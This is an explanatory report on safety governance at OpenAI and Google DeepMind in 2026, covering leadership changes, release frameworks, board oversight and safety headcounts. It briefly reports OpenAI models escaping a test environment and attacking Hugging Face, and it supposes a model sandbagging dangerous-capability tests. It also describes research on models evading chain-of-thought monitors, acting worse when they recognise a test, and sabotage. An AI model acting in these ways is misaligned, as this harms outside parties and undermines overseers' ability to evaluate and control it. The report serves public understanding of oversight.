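On 10 July 2026 Wired reported that Heidecke was leaving and that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had reorganised safety work. Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Jain became interim head of safety systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent head. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) described Heidecke's exit as part of a larger change of leadership.

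Heidecke had led Safety Systems for about two years. His work covered alignment, systems that reward a model for following written rules, and evaluations of dangerous capabilities. This included much of the work that OpenAI had divided between separate teams in 2023. When he left, OpenAI placed its safety organisation under a research leader, which The Next Web counted as the second such move in less than two years.

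The new reporting line creates the conflict of interest that advocates of separate safety teams warn about, because Glaese is also responsible for research that a safety delay would hold up. But Glaese can also impose measures that a separate safety executive might only be able to request. In August, OpenAI introduced new requirements for training runs after its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Glaese said people would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until the runs met those requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. This is some evidence that a research executive will delay research for safety, although Glaese was speaking weeks after a public embarrassment, when few colleagues would have wanted to argue.

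Other senior people left at about the same time. Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Axios also cites a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a "messy reorganization". By 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson was calling Jain "our head of safety", without the word "interim". OpenAI may have made her appointment permanent, or the spokesperson may have shortened her title.

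### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given the team's work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Altman had told employees to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on the core ChatGPT business.

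OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. The Next Web admitted that it should have asked the company before publishing. ETV Bharat received the same statement (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story when The Next Web added the denial to its own.

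Both sides agree that OpenAI has divided responsibility by subject, and that Scandinaro stayed at the company but now studies the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. The spokesperson named no successor as head of Preparedness. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether several subject leaders who report to the head of safety still count as a Preparedness team.

The accounts differ more substantially on where these people work. The Next Web's original article placed them inside the teams that ship products, which would make it harder for them to object to a launch. OpenAI said in its statement that the leaders report to the head of safety. If so, they are still in the safety organisation, although it now answers to an executive who also runs research.

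The spokesperson's three subjects match the three categories that the Preparedness Framework tracks most closely. This division should put specialists in charge of specialist tests, but it may work less well for problems that affect every subject. If a model deliberately did badly on a hacking test and then on a virology test, two leaders might each see one poor result, while someone looking at both might recognise that the model was hiding its abilities. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group would now have to make that connection.

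Under the framework in force since April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, and company leaders decide what to do about it. The Next Web therefore overstated the Preparedness team's power when it suggested that the team was responsible for deciding that a model was too dangerous. The framework gives no specific role to a Preparedness team, so OpenAI could close the team without breaking the framework's rules, though it would still need people to do the testing.

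### What reporting lines and departures reveal

According to announcements and news coverage, OpenAI's head of safety has reported to a research executive since July 2026, Safety Systems has had three heads in about two years, and Preparedness had three in less than three years. An organisation loses experience when its leaders change this often. A new head must learn which tests are unreliable and which managers will listen, and may have little time to do so before the next launch.

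Counting closed teams is less informative, because observers disagree about what to count. In July The Next Web listed Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment as closed teams. A month later it described Preparedness as the "third safety structure" that OpenAI had taken apart, and left out Mission Alignment. A closure can also mean that researchers lost their jobs and computers, or that they kept doing the same work under a different manager.

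Reporting lines do not show how much influence anyone has. An employee three levels below the chief executive who has a convincing test result may have more say over a launch than a vice president. In August 2026, after the reported end of Preparedness, OpenAI slowed work on Astra, its next major model, because the model's hacking ability might have reached the Critical level. OpenAI did not say who made that decision. Measuring the influence of safety staff would require knowing what they recommended before each release and how often executives agreed.

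### Who decides on a release

An appendix to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) formally sets out how the company organises its safety work. The latest published version appears to be from 15 April 2025. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and some powerful systems that only employees will use. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model is covered when this is unclear.

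If a new OpenAI model might be at the High level for biological weapons, staff start by running automated tests on a version that almost never refuses, because an attacker might find a way around refusals. OpenAI has already chosen the scores that would suggest danger. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report.

The group can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. Besides the test scores, members consider how reliable the tests were and any other evidence.

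If the model is at the High level, staff write a Safeguards Report describing how someone could use it to cause severe harm, which safeguards are meant to prevent this, how well they work, and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, asks for further checks, or concludes that the safeguards are inadequate. If it finds them inadequate, it can propose better safeguards or a narrower release, such as to vetted laboratories only. OpenAI asks the group to make its proposals as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm.

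The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person accepts or rejects it, decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable and makes the final decision on release. Leadership can also decide without the group taking part, so the group cannot delay a decision by withholding advice. The Preparedness Framework says the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

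Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and provides its resources. Caputo criticised this kind of dependence in 2024, but it remained in the 2025 version. A chief executive who found the group too cautious could replace its members when their terms ended.

The group's main protection is the record of its advice. OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives, its decisions and its reasoning. Any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations, with limits for very sensitive information. Employees can also report suspected breaches of the framework. A chief executive can overrule the group, but would therefore find it hard to hide this from colleagues who asked.

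Much of the procedure depends on how OpenAI defines severe harm. The framework defines it as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This threshold is far higher than the one in California's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and that it handles many smaller harms through other safety work.

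OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It would have to confirm that this had happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's. OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met these conditions, probably while losing customers to that competitor.

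OpenAI promised to stop developing any model at the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards and security controls. The 2025 version doesn't specify them, because OpenAI expected to update the document before it had a model that dangerous. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had become its first model at the Critical level, which it reached in cybersecurity.

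### A second rulebook and an unfinished rewrite

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. It mainly covers models the company has released to the public. OpenAI describes it as a way to meet baseline legal requirements, and says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework where its own practices go further.

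Not For Private Gain (2026) objects that the newer document is weaker than the older framework. It does not promise to stop development at the Critical level, and under it OpenAI "may" consult outside experts, whereas the older framework commits more firmly to working with them in some cases. The difference matters because OpenAI can be penalised under California law for breaking the newer document, while it is less clear whether the older framework is enforceable. The newer document refers readers to the older framework's appendix for details of who decides on releases, but that reference may not make the appendix legally binding.

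The May document also lists people who may propose changes to it, including the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness. Within three months, one of those posts was filled on an interim basis, and the person who had held the other had moved to different work. OpenAI's legal department oversees the changes, and the company presents important ones to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company believed the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year but only "potentially" to update it, so a long gap between versions did not necessarily break that promise. The company did not appear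 to have published the new version by early December 2026.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, OpenAI divided a model's life into three stages, which are research, use by employees and release to the public. A model must now pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI said it had held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

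These reviews should let safety staff raise problems earlier. Under the 2025 rules, the Safety Advisory Group usually considered a model when OpenAI was preparing to deploy it, although the company could choose to assess a model during development. A review before employees start using a model can catch a danger that would otherwise spread through the company's own computers, as one did in the Hugging Face incident.

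The Safety Advisory Group's role in the new process is less certain. Under the 2025 framework, the group reviews every deployment that the rules cover. In November, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. The new wording may only reflect the larger number of reviews, many of them routine, but it also allows some decisions to bypass the group, and the rewritten framework will need to specify which ones.

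### What the board's committee can stop

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the same month the company dissolved its Superalignment team. The committee's job was to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its four original members, according to OpenAI (2024). Altman, who made the final decisions on releases as chief executive, therefore also sat on the committee that reviewed them. He left the committee later that year, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

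Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review release decisions and demand reports from company leaders. If necessary, the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Releases do not need the committee's approval, so it has to notice a problem and choose to intervene.

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 strengthened the committee's position. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its legal form, while the committee stayed with the nonprofit. In return for not opposing the change, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions. One gives the nonprofit the right to approve safety and security decisions, including the power to halt a model's release, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). OpenAI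 has not published its definition of a "safety and security" decision, so the limits of this power are unclear.

Kolter described the power more modestly, telling Fortune (2025) that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He would not say whether it had ever done so. He later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed a model on many other occasions. He said the company had not resisted.

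Kolter's account of these delays is the best public evidence that a safety body at OpenAI has affected releases. OpenAI did not advertise the delays, which makes them harder to dismiss as publicity. But Kolter was describing his own committee's work, and the public doesn't know which models he meant, how long they were delayed or what OpenAI lost by waiting. It is also unclear whether safety employees had already asked for the same delays without success. If they had, the committee served one of its main purposes by giving them a second chance.

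A director who sits on both boards may find it hard to stop a release that the for-profit company badly wants. At the time of the restructuring, Kolter was the only committee member without a seat on the for-profit board, though he could attend its meetings as an observer. The Delaware agreement requires the nonprofit to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not serve on the for-profit board. OpenAI had a year to comply, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

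On 9 September 2026 Christiano announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee, more than five years after leaving OpenAI's research staff. He did not mention a seat on the for-profit board. If he has none, he is the second separate director that the agreement requires.

Christiano is also probably much more worried about AI than most corporate directors. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He thought neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk enough. He wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify.

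Expertise will help only if the committee learns about problems in time. Its members work part time, and in September Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had employees dedicated to overseeing the company. The restructuring agreements require the company to provide the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, but without its own staff, the committee depends heavily on the executives it oversees to tell it what has gone wrong. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation into the Hugging Face attack, but the public does not know whether anyone told its members about the earlier escapes from test environments.

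## How Google DeepMind has organised its safety work

Google DeepMind has had a technical team working on AGI safety since 2016, and kept it while OpenAI closed several of its own. Google has moved other safety staff around more. It brought responsible-AI researchers into DeepMind in 2024. In 2026, a few weeks after Demis Hassabis stopped running the lab, it decided to move about 90 responsibility staff out.

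### The AGI Safety and Alignment Team

The AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT) is the lab's main group for technical work on existential risk from AI. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from its own members. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe seven areas of research. They were recruiting at the time, which gave them a reason to present the team well, but they also report some failures.

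| Area | Problem | Example of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Agent control and monitorability | Catching an AI agent that misbehaves | Monitoring the agents that Google's own staff use |
| Deep alignment | Aligning Gemini in ways that should carry over to stronger models | Finding out which parts of training make Gemini safe |
| Interpretability | Understanding what happens inside a model | Checking whether suspicious behaviour had a malign motive |
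| Amplified oversight | Supervising AI on work that people can't judge unaided | Debates between AI systems |
| Alignment evaluations | Finding out whether a model would sabotage its users | Tempting a model in situations taken from real use |
| Frontier safety | Deciding which models are too dangerous and what to do about them | The Frontier Safety Framework |
| Causal alignment | Working out an AI agent's beliefs and goals from its behaviour | A proof that generally competent agents must learn a model of the world |

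ASAT used to avoid work that the developers of Gemini, Google's main AI model, considered urgent, because it took a lot of effort and the team thought current problems were a poor guide to future dangers. It preferred conceptual ideas that might still work on AI far more capable than people. Shah and Farquhar now believe the field is "fully in the midgame", and they focus more on getting safety methods into Google's products.

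They think today's models probably resemble the ones that will greatly speed up AI research, so a method that works on Gemini has a good chance of working on those models too. Later models may also keep some features of current ones, such as reasoning in readable language. And if a version of Gemini released in the near future does AI research itself, someone will need to have aligned it.

Critics who think safety research mainly serves the product would expect a lab's safety team to move towards the product, and people who favour working inside labs would want it to. ASAT's other work is better evidence of how much freedom the team has, and some of that work has little obvious commercial value.

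In debate, for example, two AI systems argue about an answer, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard ones, so that its opponent can't tell which of them contains the flaw. ASAT proposes letting the opponent put a probability on each claim. The dishonest debater must then say which probability is unreasonable, but it can't, because it has made the argument too confusing. This result is theoretical, and the team has not yet published most of its experiments on debate.

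The team has also studied people who check facts in AI answers. Evidence gathered by an AI helped them a lot, but when they also saw details such as the AI's reasoning and confidence, they could trust the AI too much, and their accuracy fell.

Some of ASAT's tests for misalignment give a model a chance to commit sabotage, which no well-behaved model would do. The researchers use real situations so that the model is less likely to recognise a test. Shah and Farquhar doubt that these tests would catch a very competent schemer, but the tests might catch an early, clumsier one. When they tested Gemini, they found that it could behave worse when it recognised a test, because it interpreted the test as one of strategic skill.

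### Changing minds about chain of thought

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A person or another AI system can read it for signs of misbehaviour. Shah and Farquhar recall that a couple of years ago most people they heard from thought reading it was nearly useless, because a model's written reasoning often doesn't reflect how it reached its answer.

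ASAT replied that unfaithful reasoning is mostly a problem on easy tasks. A model can add two small numbers without writing anything down, so its written explanation may be an afterthought. Planning a complicated cyberattack takes many steps, and a model that can't do them all internally has to write some of them out. The most worrying kinds of misbehaviour would probably also require written reasoning. The team tested the argument and reported that models struggled to evade a monitor on tasks that required such reasoning.

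The argument shows only that the information must be somewhere in the text, not that people can understand it. Models write readable reasoning largely because they learned from human language. ASAT therefore built an automated rater to measure how readable the reasoning is. It also devised a measure, opaque serial depth, that helps researchers judge whether the argument still applies to a model with a new design.

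Shah and Farquhar have the "impression" that this work helped move the field towards a tentative consensus that chains of thought are useful and worth preserving. They are well placed to notice such a change, but they are judging their own influence. ASAT wrote a position paper on the subject jointly with many other organisations, so it shares the credit. The evidence would be stronger if researchers at other labs said that ASAT's arguments had changed what they do.

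The team is also preparing for models whose reasoning nobody can read. It expects to rely next on AI control, meaning safeguards intended to work even if the model is misaligned, and it has published a plan for developing them.

### How probes got from research into Gemini

A probe is a small classifier that takes as its input the numbers a model computes while processing a request. Developers train it on examples until it can detect, say, a request for help with a cyberattack. Because the model computes those numbers anyway, a probe usually takes much less computing power to run than a second AI system that reads the whole conversation.

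In August 2024 ASAT's interpretability researchers were concentrating on a more ambitious method, sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. They applied the method to a variety of practical tasks and got mostly negative results. They then moved most of their effort to other topics and began choosing methods by how well those methods solved a particular problem.

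The researchers helped to build probes, one of those methods, into the safeguards that Google uses against misuse of Gemini, and published some of what they had learned. Shah and Farquhar say that adding them was complex because probes affect many parts of the system that runs the model. They also say that the Frontier Safety Framework led Google to start on its safeguards well before it needed them.

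The Gemini probes are the best example from DeepMind to support the case for working inside a lab, because they are a specific safeguard, in use, that safety staff helped to create. An outside researcher could have invented a similar probe but could not have installed it in Gemini. But the summary doesn't include figures for how much misuse the probes catch, and Google's security staff might eventually have built something similar without ASAT.

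### What the Frontier Safety Framework requires

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), or FSF, is now at version 3.1. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels. To set one, staff identify the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the minimum abilities it would need to do so. Version 3.1 also has Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe.

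| Subject | Threshold | Type | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Critical, with a tracked level for significant harm | Level 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Critical | Level 2+ |
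| Harmful manipulation | Substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, adding expected harm on a severe scale | Critical, exploratory | Level 2+ |
| Accelerating AI research | Has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Critical | Level 3 |
| Automating AI research | Can do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost | Critical | Level 4 |
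| Stealth and situational awareness | Google can't rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control | Tracked | None specified |

The security levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND, in which higher levels protect against more capable thieves. Google added the "2+" level to deal with insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state.

Google sets an alert threshold a little below each critical level, because a later version of a model might cross the critical level before the next full assessment. If a new version of Gemini does well enough on hacking tests to reach the alert threshold, staff judge how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response.

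If the model reaches the critical level itself, staff develop safeguards, try to defeat them, estimate how much risk remains, and argue in a safety case that this risk is acceptable. Google can release the model publicly only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts that argument.

Google requires this approval before external release. For AI research and misalignment, but not misuse, it also requires approval before high-risk internal use, such as letting the model build Google's security systems. In all these cases, Google can continue developing the model without approving the safeguards, but it must judge that security is adequate. Google must complete its full assessment of a new model's capabilities before the model's first external release, but the FSF does not clearly require staff to finish it before employees start using the model.

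Google has considerable freedom in applying these rules. It can accept weaker security than it recommends if it protects its models as well as other companies protect similar ones. It can also count a competitor's poorly protected model as a reason why releasing its own would add little risk. OpenAI's framework has a similar exception but, unlike Google's, requires the company to announce when it uses it.

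### From one team's document to Google's

Google published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit, where it promised to have such a framework. According to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, the framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. ASAT did much of the work on it at that stage.

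Version 2.0 followed in February 2025, with much more detail on the security and safeguards Google expected at each level. It also added a section on deceptive alignment, the danger that a model deliberately works around human control. Shah and Farquhar say this made Google the first company with a section on misalignment in its safety framework. The outside organisations Apollo Research and Redwood Research advised on that section, according to *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025).

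In September 2025, version 3.0 added harmful manipulation to the risks it covered. Version 3.1 came out on 17 April 2026 with less publicity, as Google DeepMind (2025) just added a note about it to the version 3.0 announcement.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, welcomes the tracked levels because they require Google to act before a risk becomes severe. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google didn't write a separate document for legal compliance, and the researcher approves of this too. But the researcher considers the tracked level for stealth arguably the most important, and finds its threshold too vague because Google doesn't explain which tests would show that a model had reached it.

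Version 3.1 also merged misalignment with AI research, although Shah and Farquhar regard the two as distinct but overlapping. Google had previously treated misalignment as an exploratory subject, and version 3.1 set out how staff should reduce the risk and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But version 2.0 had critical levels for deceptive alignment, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, whereas version 3.1 has only a tracked threshold for stealth. Under version 3.1, a model that was very good at evading oversight but had not substantially accelerated AI research would not need a safety case.

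Work on the framework has spread from ASAT to what Shah and Farquhar call "a huge number of teams across Google". Version 3.1 refers to "Google" where earlier versions referred to Google DeepMind. Spreading the work is probably necessary, because safeguards such as probes need the cooperation of engineers across the company, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell who is responsible when something goes wrong.

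The governance section Google added to version 3.1 is a single short paragraph. In it, Google promises clear responsibilities, reviews by legal, compliance and safety staff, and a way to escalate problems. The GovAI researcher objects that Google doesn't explain who makes which decisions, who can block a release, or what happens when teams disagree.

### The two councils

DeepMind has described two internal councils that might be part of that unnamed governance function. One, the Responsibility and Safety Council, reviews research, projects and outside collaborations against the AI Principles, Google's published ethical rules. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, co-chair the council, according to the *Responsibility & Safety* page on the lab's website.

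The AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, considers extreme risks from future systems. Dragan and colleagues wrote that it analyses AGI risk, recommends safety measures, and works closely with the Responsibility and Safety Council. For example, a team proposing to give an AI agent unusual freedom might get a project review from that council and advice on loss of control from Legg's.

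DeepMind says both councils review, advise and recommend. It does not say publicly that either can stop a release, or disclose how often they meet or whether managers have ever rejected their advice. Legg's seniority may give his council influence beyond its formal role, but this also makes the council dependent on one person.

It is unclear whether both councils still exist in this form. Belias, then DeepMind's head of product policy and partnerships, described them in a September 2024 presentation (Belias 2024), and DeepMind's website still listed them in March 2026. The FSF published in April 2026 mentions neither. Google does not appear to have confirmed since the reorganisation of August and September 2026 that either still operates.

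The reorganisation could have affected both. King ran responsibility work, and Google has since moved a large part of it out of DeepMind. Legg's council relied on responsibility staff for its administration. Google DeepMind's 2024 job advertisement *AGI Safety Manager* was for a post in the Responsible Development and Innovation team that included managing the council's operation. It is not clear whether that team was moved.

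### Responsibility staff move in, then out

In April 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved the responsible-AI teams in Google Research to DeepMind. He told employees in *Building for our AI future* that he wanted the teams "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google had recently moved some other responsibility teams to its central Trust and Safety group, where it was spending more on testing. Pichai said these changes would make responsibilities clearer and help developers learn from problems users encountered.

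In late August 2026, Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was about to move DeepMind's AI responsibility team to its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. Woo had seen the internal email announcing the change, according to *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026). The team had roughly 90 people, and the move was due in early September as part of a wider reorganisation (*Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul*, DIGITIMES, 2026).

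The team's work included testing models for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers and studying how chatbots affect users psychologically. According to a fuller account of the Journal's report, Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, some members feared losing their independence and seeing less of what Gemini's developers were doing. With less access, they might not know which questions to study. Several asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused.

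Google replied that many of its teams work on safety and responsibility, and that "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" would help them inform the safety of its models. Two years earlier, in 2024, Pichai had wanted responsibility staff to be close to the people building the models. Both aims are reasonable, but the staff's main fear was that they would lose that closeness to the model builders.

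The fear about independence is harder to assess. Testers moved out of DeepMind no longer work for the executive who has to get Gemini released, which is what advocates of separate safety teams usually want. But global affairs staff have to persuade governments that Google's products are safe, so an alarming test result would be unwelcome there too. Having testers report to the board or to independent auditors would avoid both problems.

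Google had already combined safety with policy to some extent. According to a Stanford profile, DeepMind vice president Tom Lue oversaw teams including legal affairs, public policy, and frontier AI safety and governance. The 2026 move went further by taking the responsibility team out of the lab. The move also matters for the FSF because Google has a critical level for biological and chemical weapons, among other subjects. If the testers get access to new models late, Google will have less time to act on what they find.

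Reports of the move mention the responsibility team but not ASAT. Researchers who study loss of control may therefore have stayed alongside Gemini's developers, while many of the people who test for misuse were moved away.

### Hassabis gives up the chief executive's job

On 5 August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became the lab's chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the lab's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president and reports to Pichai. Pichai and Hassabis write in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Kavukcuoglu oversees the Gemini models, frontier research and the Gemini app.

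Pichai told staff that Google had to accelerate its work and stay at the frontier. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt close and that he wanted time to think about the larger picture. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Hassabis would study the effects of AGI on society and would have few direct reports. He may therefore spend more time on AI risk than before, but with less control over what DeepMind does about it.

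Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that many people at Google had trusted Hassabis to be a good steward of increasingly powerful AI. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, Kavukcuoglu told staff that the mission of building AI responsibly had not changed, but that they must work with "absolute intention and velocity". His main job is to deliver Gemini on schedule, and a safety delay would make that harder.

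The new titles may affect release decisions less than they suggest, because Kavukcuoglu had already been more formally involved than Hassabis in recent releases. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling of Google's DeepMind* (Nolan, 2026), an engineer said the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Another engineer called the change a "small step" in a gradual loss of independence. Google disputed this, saying DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research freedom.

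But a day after the announcement, managers told staff at a company meeting that some teams would move from DeepMind into the rest of Google, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*. Google was also under commercial pressure because its flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed several release dates. Safety staff at DeepMind now have to make their case to managers who are trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

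### DeepMind compared with OpenAI

DeepMind's technical safety researchers have had a more stable position within the company than OpenAI's, although its responsibility staff have not. ASAT is fairly open about its research, including methods that failed, but Google publishes much less than OpenAI about who decides whether a model is safe enough. OpenAI names the advisory group, the executive who makes the decision and the directors who can reverse it. OpenAI also gives safety more formal independence, because a committee of its nonprofit can halt a release and, according to its chair, has asked for delays. Google has not described any body outside its management with a similar power over Gemini, or said whether either of DeepMind's councils has ever delayed a model.

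## What headcounts and surveys show

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish how many of their employees work on preventing catastrophic harm, and nobody appears to have published a representative survey of what frontier-lab staff think. The public evidence consists of a few estimates, some testimony, and surveys of other people.

### How many people work on safety

In August 2024 Kokotajlo estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 of them were left. Goldman named eight researchers who had left, besides Sutskever and Leike. The estimate covers only losses from that group and leaves out anyone OpenAI hired as a replacement. Kokotajlo had also resigned that April, so he no longer had first-hand knowledge of who was working on what.

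Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, gave a much larger number when he testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety, according to techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. He counted the safety systems, preparedness and alignment teams, the team that writes the company's specification of how its models should behave, and other teams that carry out investigations.

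Kolter's figure includes people who safeguard current products and Kokotajlo's doesn't, so the two figures don't show that OpenAI's safety staff grew from 16 to 200 in less than two years. Kolter didn't say in his testimony how many of the 200 study loss of control, the work Kokotajlo thought OpenAI was neglecting.

Olson (2026) tried to compare several labs in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. The labs declined to give her staff numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, for an estimate. It found 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, which together had more than 11,000 employees. Of the 373, 119 worked at Anthropic.

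Mint's version of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, explains the method. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It defined safety broadly to include alignment, security and protecting users from psychosis. It also counted fellows on temporary contracts and people in bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws.

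The three largest labs told Olson the estimates were too low but still didn't provide their own. Anthropic said safety was part of all its key teams and that the figure of 119 "materially understates" how many people work on reducing risks from advanced AI.

Other numbers from 2026 suggest that the labs are at least partly right. Glass.ai's total leaves 254 people for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI together. If 200 worked at OpenAI, only 54 would remain for the other two, yet the responsibility team that Google moved out of DeepMind alone had about 90 members. Glass.ai either missed many people or excluded work that OpenAI and Google regard as safety.

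Counts that include only full-time technical AI safety staff are much smaller. Rough estimates for 2025 are 15 people at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic. These are guesses based on websites and published research, so they probably miss employees whose work is confidential and those who spend only part of their week on safety research.

### How the safety share depends on who is counted

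OpenAI is an example of how much the definition matters. The company had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), an anonymous blog post. The post is a weak source, but its numbers are good enough for an illustration.

| Who counts as safety staff | Safety staff | Compared with | Share |
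|---|---|---|---|
| AGI safety researchers, using Kokotajlo's 2024 figure | 16 | 4,500 employees | 0.4% |
| Everyone in Kolter's figure | 200 | 4,500 employees | 4.4% |
| The same 200, after OpenAI grows without hiring more safety staff | 200 | 8,000 employees | 2.5% |
| The same 200, compared with researchers and engineers only | 200 | 2,250 employees | 8.9% |
| The 200, plus the working time of 500 engineers who spend a tenth of it on safety | 250 | 4,500 employees | 5.6% |
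| The 200, plus all 500 of those engineers | 700 | 4,500 employees | 15.6% |

The example uses an invented figure of 500 engineers and assumes that half of OpenAI's employees are researchers or engineers. Kokotajlo's figure is also older than the workforce total. Even so, the example shows that a critic could put a company's safety share at 0.4% and a press officer could put it at 15.6% without either lying.

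The share of safety staff can also fall when nobody leaves. OpenAI would need about 155 more safety staff to keep its share at 4.4% while growing to 8,000 employees. But much of the growth at these companies is in sales. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, sales-related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Hiring a thousand salespeople would make a lab look less interested in safety without changing the ratio of its safety researchers to the people building more powerful models. That ratio is probably more important, but there are no good public figures for it.

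Reorganisations cause a similar problem. DeepMind employs about 4,000 people, so moving 90 responsibility staff to another part of Google would cut the safety share of its workforce by about two percentage points, even if they kept doing the same work.

Comparisons between labs are a little more informative when one firm has counted safety staff at all of them in the same way. If Anthropic had about 1,500 employees, as Intelligibberish reports, Glass.ai's figures imply that safety staff made up about 8% of its workforce and a little under 3% at the other three labs combined. The difference fits Anthropic's reputation, but because Anthropic advertises its concern for safety, its employees may also be more likely to mention safety on LinkedIn, which would make them easier for Glass.ai to find.

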